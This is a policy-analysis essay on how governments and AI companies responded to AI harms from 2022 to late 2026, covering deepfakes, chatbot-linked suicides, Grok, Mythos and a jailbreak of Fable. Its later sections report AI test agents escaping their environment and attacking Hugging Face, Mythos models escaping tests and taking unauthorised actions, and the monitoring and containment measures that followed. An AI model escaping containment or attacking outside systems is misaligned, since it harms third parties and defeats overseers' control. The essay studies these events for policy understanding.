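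When ChatGPT was released, the European Union already had a draft law, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by its use, such as hiring or policing, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators had begun to discuss such rules before ChatGPT, and during 2023 they added duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The EU could bring the act into force in August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release, only because it had started work well before the alarm.

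AI's capabilities drove this surge. Reports of harm from AI, including wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, had appeared for years without causing anything comparable. Because governments were responding to what AI might later be able to do, they mostly created ways to find out more, through tests, reports and summits.

### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

California came closest to enacting a strict American AI law. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required precautions against catastrophic harm from developers of models costing more than $100 million to train, and exposed developers who did not take them to lawsuits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did some prominent Democrats in Congress, who feared it would drive the industry away. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated models based on their size instead of how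 people used them.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". That June, the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Britain's institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

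Downs's third stage explains part of this, because the argument over SB 1047 was about cost and its opponents had a great deal to lose. But Downs was describing a public that gets bored or discouraged, and this retreat happened among officials. In Washington it happened largely because an election replaced them. Trump had campaigned on revoking the order, and a change of government can reverse a policy without anyone changing their mind.

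The other difference is that Downs thought conditions were usually worst before the public noticed them. AI models improved throughout the retreat, so any danger from their abilities grew while governments paid less attention to it. Neither the harm AI had caused nor its capability explains the timing of the retreat. The lack of a catastrophe probably made the retreat easier, since nobody could point to deaths that SB 1047 would have prevented.

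Attention stayed above its 2022 level. The European rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The American institute survived under its new name and kept its testing staff, much like the replaced organisations Peters and Hogwood counted.

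### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave it only to selected partners so they could fix their software first. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to discuss the danger, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported.

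The administration then considered ideas that it had recently mocked. Platformer reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. The director of the National Economic Council suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In early May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was founded during the first surge, would review them.

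President Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but the White House called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Semafor reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded officials to shelve the order, which OpenAI supported. Musk denied being responsible, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave the president's own dislike of regulation as the main reason for the cancellation.

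Sacks, who had been Trump's chief AI adviser, accepted that Mythos was dangerous but objected that requiring approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already voluntarily keeping such models from the public.

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

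An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that Mythos had done very little to change the administration's overall approach. Most large developers had already agreed to let the government test their models, and the order mainly extended this arrangement to more agencies.

### The forced withdrawal of two models

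On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government directed Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. (Fable was a version of Mythos with more safeguards, for general use.) The ban, issued under export-control powers, covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

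Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company thought governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set out in law.

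The government relaxed the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

It is hard to tell how much of this was alarm about AI. A commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously frightened and were continuing a feud with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Bove also cites a report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

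The government's treatment of OpenAI is evidence that its dispute with Anthropic was not purely a feud. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it could not release the model generally until officials agreed in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, since no company can regard a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group that often criticizes Trump, but its account of the sequence of events does not depend on its politics. *The Many Open Questions* (2026), by Conner, who also wrote the Center's analysis, notes that the administration had still not published its voluntary framework in October.

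Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) disputes that any of this showed a change in attitude, and describes the June order as another example of the president preferring personal discretion to ordinary rule-making. The two readings are compatible, since officials can become more afraid of a technology and still respond in their usual way.

As in 2023, governments were alarmed by what AI could do and did not wait for someone to be hurt. But Mythos demonstrated a specific ability that officials could check, and the National Security Agency was soon using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. That ability also threatened banks and government networks, which agencies already had a duty to protect. The warnings of 2023 were broader and mostly about future systems, so they gave no particular official a reason to act immediately.

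Acting quickly meant relying on measures that might not last. The June order came eight weeks after Mythos was announced, while Biden's order came 11 months after ChatGPT. Neither order was a law, and Biden's lasted less than 15 months. The export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Congress had still not passed a law on the dangers of the most advanced models.

### A faked call from the President

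Governments responded very differently to some narrower AI harms. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call urging them not to vote, in what sounded like President Biden's voice. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for a rival candidate, had paid someone to make the recording with AI. He later said he wanted to draw attention to the danger.

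On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That 1991 law already restricted calls with artificial or recorded voices unless the recipient had agreed to them. The commission had begun an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, and it had the authority to act without Congress. It later fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from.

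The ruling did not extend the existing law, so it did not cover faked videos or online advertisements. That September, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on deceptive AI in campaigns. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the state criminal charges in 2025.

### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had been sharing fake, AI-generated nude images of female classmates. *From Incidents to Insights* describes the response. Parents wrote to one another and met to demand action from the school. The police opened an investigation but never recovered the images. A 14-year-old victim, who said more than 30 girls were affected, started a charity with her mother and lobbied in Washington. The Justice Department said it could prosecute such cases under existing child pornography law, but could not name one it had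 prosecuted.

Representative Joe Morelle, a Democrat, had already proposed a federal ban on sharing such images, and Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, now joined him. Congress passed a different bill, the Take It Down Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced in June 2024 after a similar case in Texas. The House approved it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, about 19 months after the Westfield case became public. The act made it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, and gave websites a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a complaint.

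The act passed while the federal government was retreating from AI regulation, under a president who had revoked the main federal order on AI safety. It mostly extended an idea legislators already accepted, since nearly every state had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent. Civil liberties groups warned that websites would delete lawful material to be safe, but few politicians wanted to vote against the bill.

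The 19-month figure also depends on where the count begins. People had been making sexual deepfakes of actresses since 2017, and Virginia banned sharing them in 2019. Federal law came more than seven years after the first of these deepfakes.

### Why an unknown culprit can lead to a law

*From Incidents to Insights* shows how unusual the Westfield response was. It examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 reports related to them. Only 48 of the incidents (5%) had a report that editors had tagged as a response. Almost all of the tagged reports described what victims, legislators or others did, or what a company said when a journalist or regulator asked.

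Nobody knew who had made or used the AI system in 9.4% of all incidents, but these cases made up 29% of the incidents with a response. Four-fifths of these cases involved deepfakes. Incidents in which one known organisation had both made and used the system made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response.

According to the study, victims of an anonymous deepfake turn to legislators because they have no one to complain to or sue. If a known company has caused the harm, victims can demand an apology or a refund, and regulators can use existing laws. In seven cases, large technology companies had harmed their own users and a response followed. Public authorities held the company to account in three of them, sometimes under ordinary trading or data-protection law.

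The numbers are small, since 29% of 48 incidents is only 14. Tagging began just as deepfakes were becoming common, so recent deepfake cases may have been more likely to be tagged than older incidents of other kinds. The Westfield victims were children, and people might have sympathized with them even if everyone had known who made the images.

The study criticises the debate over deepfakes for focusing on the people who make them and ignoring the social media companies that let those people post anonymously. The Take It Down Act partly addresses this by requiring websites to remove images, since a regulator can find a website even when nobody can identify the culprit.

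### Teenagers' deaths and chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. OpenAI denies causing his death.

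OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days after the Raine family sued. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, limit when and how the teenager used ChatGPT, and receive a warning if the system detected signs of serious distress. The company acted much sooner after the lawsuit than after the death. This suggests that public and legal pressure mattered, although OpenAI had said it was already working on such protections.

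California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025, about 12 months after Garcia's lawsuit and almost 20 months after her son's death. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced it in January, and Garcia campaigned for it. Companies that offer companion chatbots must now have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a child, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue.

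Governments had less law to build on here than in the deepfake cases, because no law dealt with a machine that behaves like a friend. At the conference panel Bracy reported on, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute said that governments had needed whistleblowers and internal company studies before they could act on social media. Chatbots, by contrast, keep a written record of what they tell users, so the families who sued could quote the conversations in court documents, and journalists could print them the same day.

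Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could show the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom said the bill might amount to a total ban. The deaths made some law very likely, but the burden on companies and users limited how strict it was.

### Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot Grok, made by Musk's xAI, would edit photos of real women and children to undress them or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

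Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia followed the next day. On 12 January Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act of 2023. X at first limited Grok's image editing to paying customers, then announced on 14 January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access after X gave them assurances.

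These governments needed no new law because they knew who ran the system and already had powers over it. Where they did want a new rule, most of the legislative work was already done. In June 2025, the British Parliament had made it a crime to create such images, but ministers only brought the offence into force in February 2026, about six weeks after the scandal began. The United States was less ready because, although the Take It Down Act had been law for eight months, websites had until May 2026 to set up their removal systems.

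### Why narrow harms led to law sooner

The intervals below run from the event that drew attention to the main government action.

| Event | Action | Interval | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | Ruling on AI voices | 18 days | 1991 law and an open inquiry |
| Grok images | British offence in force | About 6 weeks | Offence passed in 2025 |
| Mythos Preview | US executive order | 8 weeks | Testing body and voluntary agreements |
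| ChatGPT | Biden's executive order | 11 months | Voluntary promises by companies |
| Lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death | California's SB 243 | 12 months | No law on companion chatbots |
| Westfield deepfakes | Take It Down Act | 19 months | State laws on real images |
| ChatGPT | EU AI Act in force | 20 months | Draft law from 2021 |
| ChatGPT | California's SB 53 | 34 months | Failed bill, SB 1047 |

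General alarm sometimes led to faster action than narrow harms did. The response to Mythos, for example, took less time than the Take It Down Act. But a president can sign an order without building a majority, and a successor can revoke it just as easily. In the United States, legislation on narrow harms came much sooner than legislation on general risks. California passed a law on the most advanced models almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and Congress had passed none by July 2026.

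Governor Newsom's decisions in September 2024 are the best evidence that the subject explains the difference in response, since the governor, the legislature and the month were the same. Shortly before he vetoed SB 1047, he signed a law that made it a crime to create and distribute sexual deepfakes, along with more than a dozen other bills on generative AI. Hardly any business depends on selling sexual deepfakes, so the issue never reached Downs's third stage, when people realize how much a solution would cost. SB 1047 would have imposed costs on some of the state's richest companies.

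People also agreed about what was wrong. A legislator can oppose faked images of children without having an opinion on whether AI will threaten humanity, a question on which experts disagree. A standard objection to rules on advanced models was that they would let China win a technological race, but it is hard to argue that a ban on such images would do so.

Part of the gap exists because extending laws about real images to cover fake ones is a smaller job than deciding who may release a powerful model. Narrow laws also do less, and none of the rules on robocalls, deepfakes or companion chatbots would have affected Mythos.

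These cases are also famous partly because rules followed. *From Incidents to Insights* found only one tagged response, covering two incidents, in its group of cases where a government had used a known company's AI and harmed the public. That group included wrongful arrests. In one case, a man in Chicago spent almost a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the charge, on evidence from a system whose maker says it can locate gunshots by their sound. The harm was specific and serious, and the system's maker and user were both known. But the man was an adult accused of murder, and the police would have had to change.

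## What followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but no human had told the agents to attack anyone.

Companies and governments did a great deal about AI in the four and a half months after the break-in, but some of it may have had other causes. The American government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, congressional elections were coming in November, and AI systems were improving quickly. A statement that names the incident is some evidence of a link, although people also use recent scandals to promote what they already wanted. A new measure is better evidence if it corrects something that went wrong in July or costs a company money.

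### The first ten days

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models were responsible and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". It tightened the controls on its research systems, which slowed its research somewhat. OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long, because Hugging Face already suspected a leading AI company. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives wanted to know more and that OpenAI had promised a technical report.

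The attack probably drew more attention than an earlier incident with Anthropic's Mythos Preview because it had an outside victim. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, Mythos had also escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to, but hardly anyone in the media or government reacted when Anthropic disclosed this in April. People were alarmed about Mythos that month because it could find flaws in other people's software.

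Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded within a day by presenting the AI Kill Switch Act on 22 July. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to slow or shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The break-in gave Lieu and Moran an opportunity to present the bill, but few people could write one like it overnight. They probably had most of it ready beforehand, as was the case with the proposals behind the American drug and chemical laws.

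Other companies used the incident to argue against restrictions. On 24 July many of them signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later dozens of companies, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence. In its announcement, Nvidia cited the experience of Hugging Face, which had turned to a Chinese open-weight model after a closed model refused to help it against the intruders.

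*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) interprets these moves as an effort to head off a government crackdown. Axios had reported on 20 July, before the news about OpenAI, that the administration was considering a ban on the best Chinese models. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since it sells chips to the people who run open models. The break-in therefore gave the alliance a strong argument but was probably not its motive. Anthropic stayed out of the alliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban but wanted the government to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

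By 30 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, says the wave of incidents prompted the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a longer build-up, in which Anthropic had called on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, for a coordinated way to pause AI. The break-in may still have made many more people willing to sign.

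### Did hype point regulators at the wrong problem?

The law professor Kate Klonick thought officials in Washington were learning the wrong lesson. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), an essay in Lawfare, Klonick argues that OpenAI described its own mistake as proof of how powerful its models were. "The apology doubles as an advertisement", Klonick writes, for a company that was preparing to go public. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps market its products.

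Klonick is concerned that the description of a problem affects the choice of remedy, and does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack. Klonick thinks the evidence shows an ordinary company cutting corners: OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test, contained the models badly and exposed an outsider to harm, and no law required independent oversight. The remedies for that are compulsory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to third parties. A kill switch looks sensible if the problem is instead a machine that is too powerful. Klonick also warns that a bad rule is hard to remove once companies have built their systems around it, as with cookie notices on websites.

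Several security experts agreed that OpenAI's disclosure sounded promotional. Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that it was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published four weeks after Klonick's essay, supports much of the argument about carelessness. It acknowledges that the company already had monitoring tools but had not used them on these tests. The version of those tools that OpenAI was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls that OpenAI applies to ordinary ChatGPT users reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

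People who saw a real loss of control could accept all of this. OpenAI left safeguards off, but the agents still chose to attack somebody, and safeguards are needed only because a system may do something its makers did not intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls it a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, agents with the same faults and greater abilities could be able to take over the entire internet.

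OpenAI also did not connect its agents to the break-in until more than a week after it began, so it is hard to say that the company was in control of them. The law professor Peter Salib said on the Lawfare podcast that OpenAI basically did not know until Hugging Face told it about the hack. OpenAI says its own security alert on 19 July led it to the connection.

The two sides disagree most about how much ordinary safeguards can do. Even if safeguards made attacks a hundred times rarer, the number of remaining attacks would depend on how many agents a company runs. Suppose 1 test in 100 leads to an attack without safeguards and 1 in 10,000 with them. A company that runs a million tests would still have about 100 attacks. More capable agents might also learn to get around the safeguards, in which case better audits would not be enough.

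Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) takes a position between the two. It calls the event a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, but says its implications are real and extend well beyond one company.

Klonick's prediction about remedies has held up only partly, because people with very different views of the danger often asked for the same things. Some people who feared the machines did want blunt measures. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, proposed making the most advanced AI illegal. But the Kill Switch Act also included compulsory incident reports, which are on Klonick's list. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies, which is a form of independent audit, and California later sued OpenAI over its safeguards.

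### OpenAI's "warning shot" and Anthropic's own incidents

In early August, the attorneys general of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve every record of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Such a demand often comes before a lawsuit, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law.

Later that month OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" its most advanced models, according to MLex's *OpenAI to slow launch of new AI models after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classifies as critical. Astra was not the model that had attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have slowed down even without the attack. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in July that the break-in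 forced the company to pause training.

On 26 August OpenAI published its full report and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The phrase required little of the company, but some of the changes it announced that day were expensive. Its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold, and it had moved staff to security and safety work.

Several of the new rules also closely match what had gone wrong. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company had missed or failed to act on earlier signs,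 and OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a test. Concern about Astra alone would not explain these clearer rules, so they are some of the best evidence that the incident changed how OpenAI works.

OpenAI remained competitive despite the slowdown. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model second among all models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

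Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Around the start of September, Anthropic said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks afterwards. It also said it had built a system to block any apparent attempt to escape a test, and had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computers by default.

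OpenAI's disclosure may have encouraged Anthropic to look for similar failures, and it made an admission less embarrassing. But a government institute had been running one of the tests, so Anthropic would have found it hard to keep that case private. Anthropic's own incidents are also a simpler explanation for its pause than OpenAI's. Some of the extra caution began in April, three months before the break-in, when Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security work.

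Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of a nonprofit that works on AI standards. Adler welcomed both companies' pauses as a first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has stopped training a model, although anyone can check whether it has released one.

*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, says that many people who follow the industry became more alarmed as more details came out, partly because of the poor state of supervision and safety culture at the leading companies. Klonick's diagnosis is similar, although Mowshowitz is far more worried about the models themselves.

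### The September calls for a slowdown

In the second week of September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that spread widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI the same week. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he asked for internal messages and technical records by 1 October and accused the company of giving outside investigators too little access. The inquiry was about the break-in, but Hawley's letter also cited the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger. The inquiry began seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but within days of the resignation, so the resignation may explain its timing.

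On Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed slower development within nine hours. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Washington time. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m.

In his essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He also urges every leading AI company to act as if the attack had happened to it. Waymo had taken the opposite view of Uber's fatal crash in 2018.

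Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's conclusion in a sentence or two, so it is harder to tell how much the break-in mattered to them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggests another motive, which is that the companies might avoid stricter limits by proposing their own. The congressional elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and legislators had noticed that they could win votes by attacking AI companies. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, notes instead that the agreement came after Coxon's resignation.

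Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do. If that was the real reason, the incident and its aftermath cost OpenAI a great deal, and Klonick's idea of the break-in as an advertisement for a share sale is less convincing. But a company may have many reasons to postpone a sale, and safety sounds better than poor market conditions.

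David Sacks, the former Trump adviser who had opposed compulsory approval of new models, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they did not, their calls were a bid to control regulation or an election trick. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also criticised Amodei, but doubted that the industry should police itself. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing its own share sale.

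The companies' one concrete promise was to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The promise directly addressed the complaint that outsiders could not verify a slowdown, but it left the companies to decide what "similar" meant.

Within two days, President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down AI. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his position mainly to rivalry with China and describes Congress as divided and inactive. Garekar thought significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident, which implies that the break-in was not major enough. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*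 (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that experts feared time was running out for American regulation as the elections approached.

Amodei had partly conceded the president's point. The essay says that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. The remaining disagreement between the companies and the president is about how large that lead is and how much of it to give up for safety.

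### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, while OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

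The possible connection with the break-in is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the incident with OpenAI's agreement. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. METR also works with OpenAI on other matters, so the disputed communications may not have concerned Hugging Face.

If the researchers are right, OpenAI was punishing contact with outside evaluators less than a month after promising to let such people into its offices. OpenAI says it was enforcing confidentiality rules, which a company needs even more when outsiders work inside it. The effect on other employees may be the same either way. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Staff had noticed signs of trouble at OpenAI weeks before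 the break-in, so the company has good reason to want employees to speak up.

### California's lawsuit and China's warning

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No other government action is more closely connected to the incident, which is the basis of the case. The lawsuit also fits Klonick's view that the public should hold OpenAI responsible for carelessness, and it does not require a court to decide whether AI threatens humanity.

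The same month, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that a sudden acceleration in AI could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted on LessWrong in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

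The warning about escaping constraints fits both the July break-in and Anthropic's incidents, and researchers had been reporting similar behaviour in tests since before then. China's planning agency had said on 3 November that the country would speed up its AI legislation. The essay is good evidence that concern in China had reached a high level, but weak evidence that the break-in caused it. In September, Berkowitz had written that nobody in China was having the same second thoughts as the American companies.

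### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.) Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what their makers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects that included alignment.

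Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, which seems to rule out a new failure at Anthropic. But the delay put into practice the policy he had proposed in September partly because of the Hugging Face incident. The break-in probably influenced the decision indirectly, by helping to persuade him that the whole industry should slow down.

Competition might have discouraged Anthropic from delaying, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and six weeks is a large part of such a lead. Anthropic had also just gone public, on 19 November, and its new shareholders had no obvious reason to welcome a delay. No team in the Intelligence Rising games ever delayed its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns. Anthropic postponed training, which is easier than postponing the release of a finished system, but it did so without a law or an agreement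 with its rivals, and that answers part of Sacks's challenge.

The delay probably gave everyone else little extra time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and its rivals did not have to stop. The estimate does not measure any safety improvements a company may make to its own next model in those six weeks.

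### What had become binding by December?

Most of these steps were statements, investigations or voluntary changes. The table sorts the main ones by what they could make a company do.

| Step | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only if Congress passes it |
| OpenAI's new monitoring rules | No, OpenAI can change them |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | No, a voluntary promise |
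| Attorneys general's letter | It covers OpenAI's records, not its conduct |
| Senator Hawley's inquiry | No, unless the Senate issues a subpoena |
| California's lawsuit | Only if a court orders something or OpenAI settles |
| Anthropic's delay | No, Anthropic can start training when it likes |

None of the new government steps had set a standard for how companies must contain the agents they test, and the testing arrangements in the president's June order were also voluntary. The strongest government powers were in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were not a response to the break-in, as the law had set their start date long before the attack by OpenAI's agents.

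The incident gave the Commission a reason to use its powers. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and these disclosures helped expose them to a possible fine.

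Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission cannot impose the Act's large fines for what happened in July. Klonick had pointed out the same gap in most existing and proposed AI rules, which do not apply to systems that a company uses only internally. Models in an internal test attacked Hugging Face, and the one that did most of the damage was never meant for release.

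## How far has public worry about AI risen, and did incidents raise it?

Americans grew more worried about AI in the year before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Answers to the few questions that pollsters repeated word for word barely changed afterwards. Our World in Data points out that most surveys of opinion about AI cover only a single moment. A poll that finds high worry in September 2026 therefore cannot show by itself whether worry was lower in June.

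### The baseline

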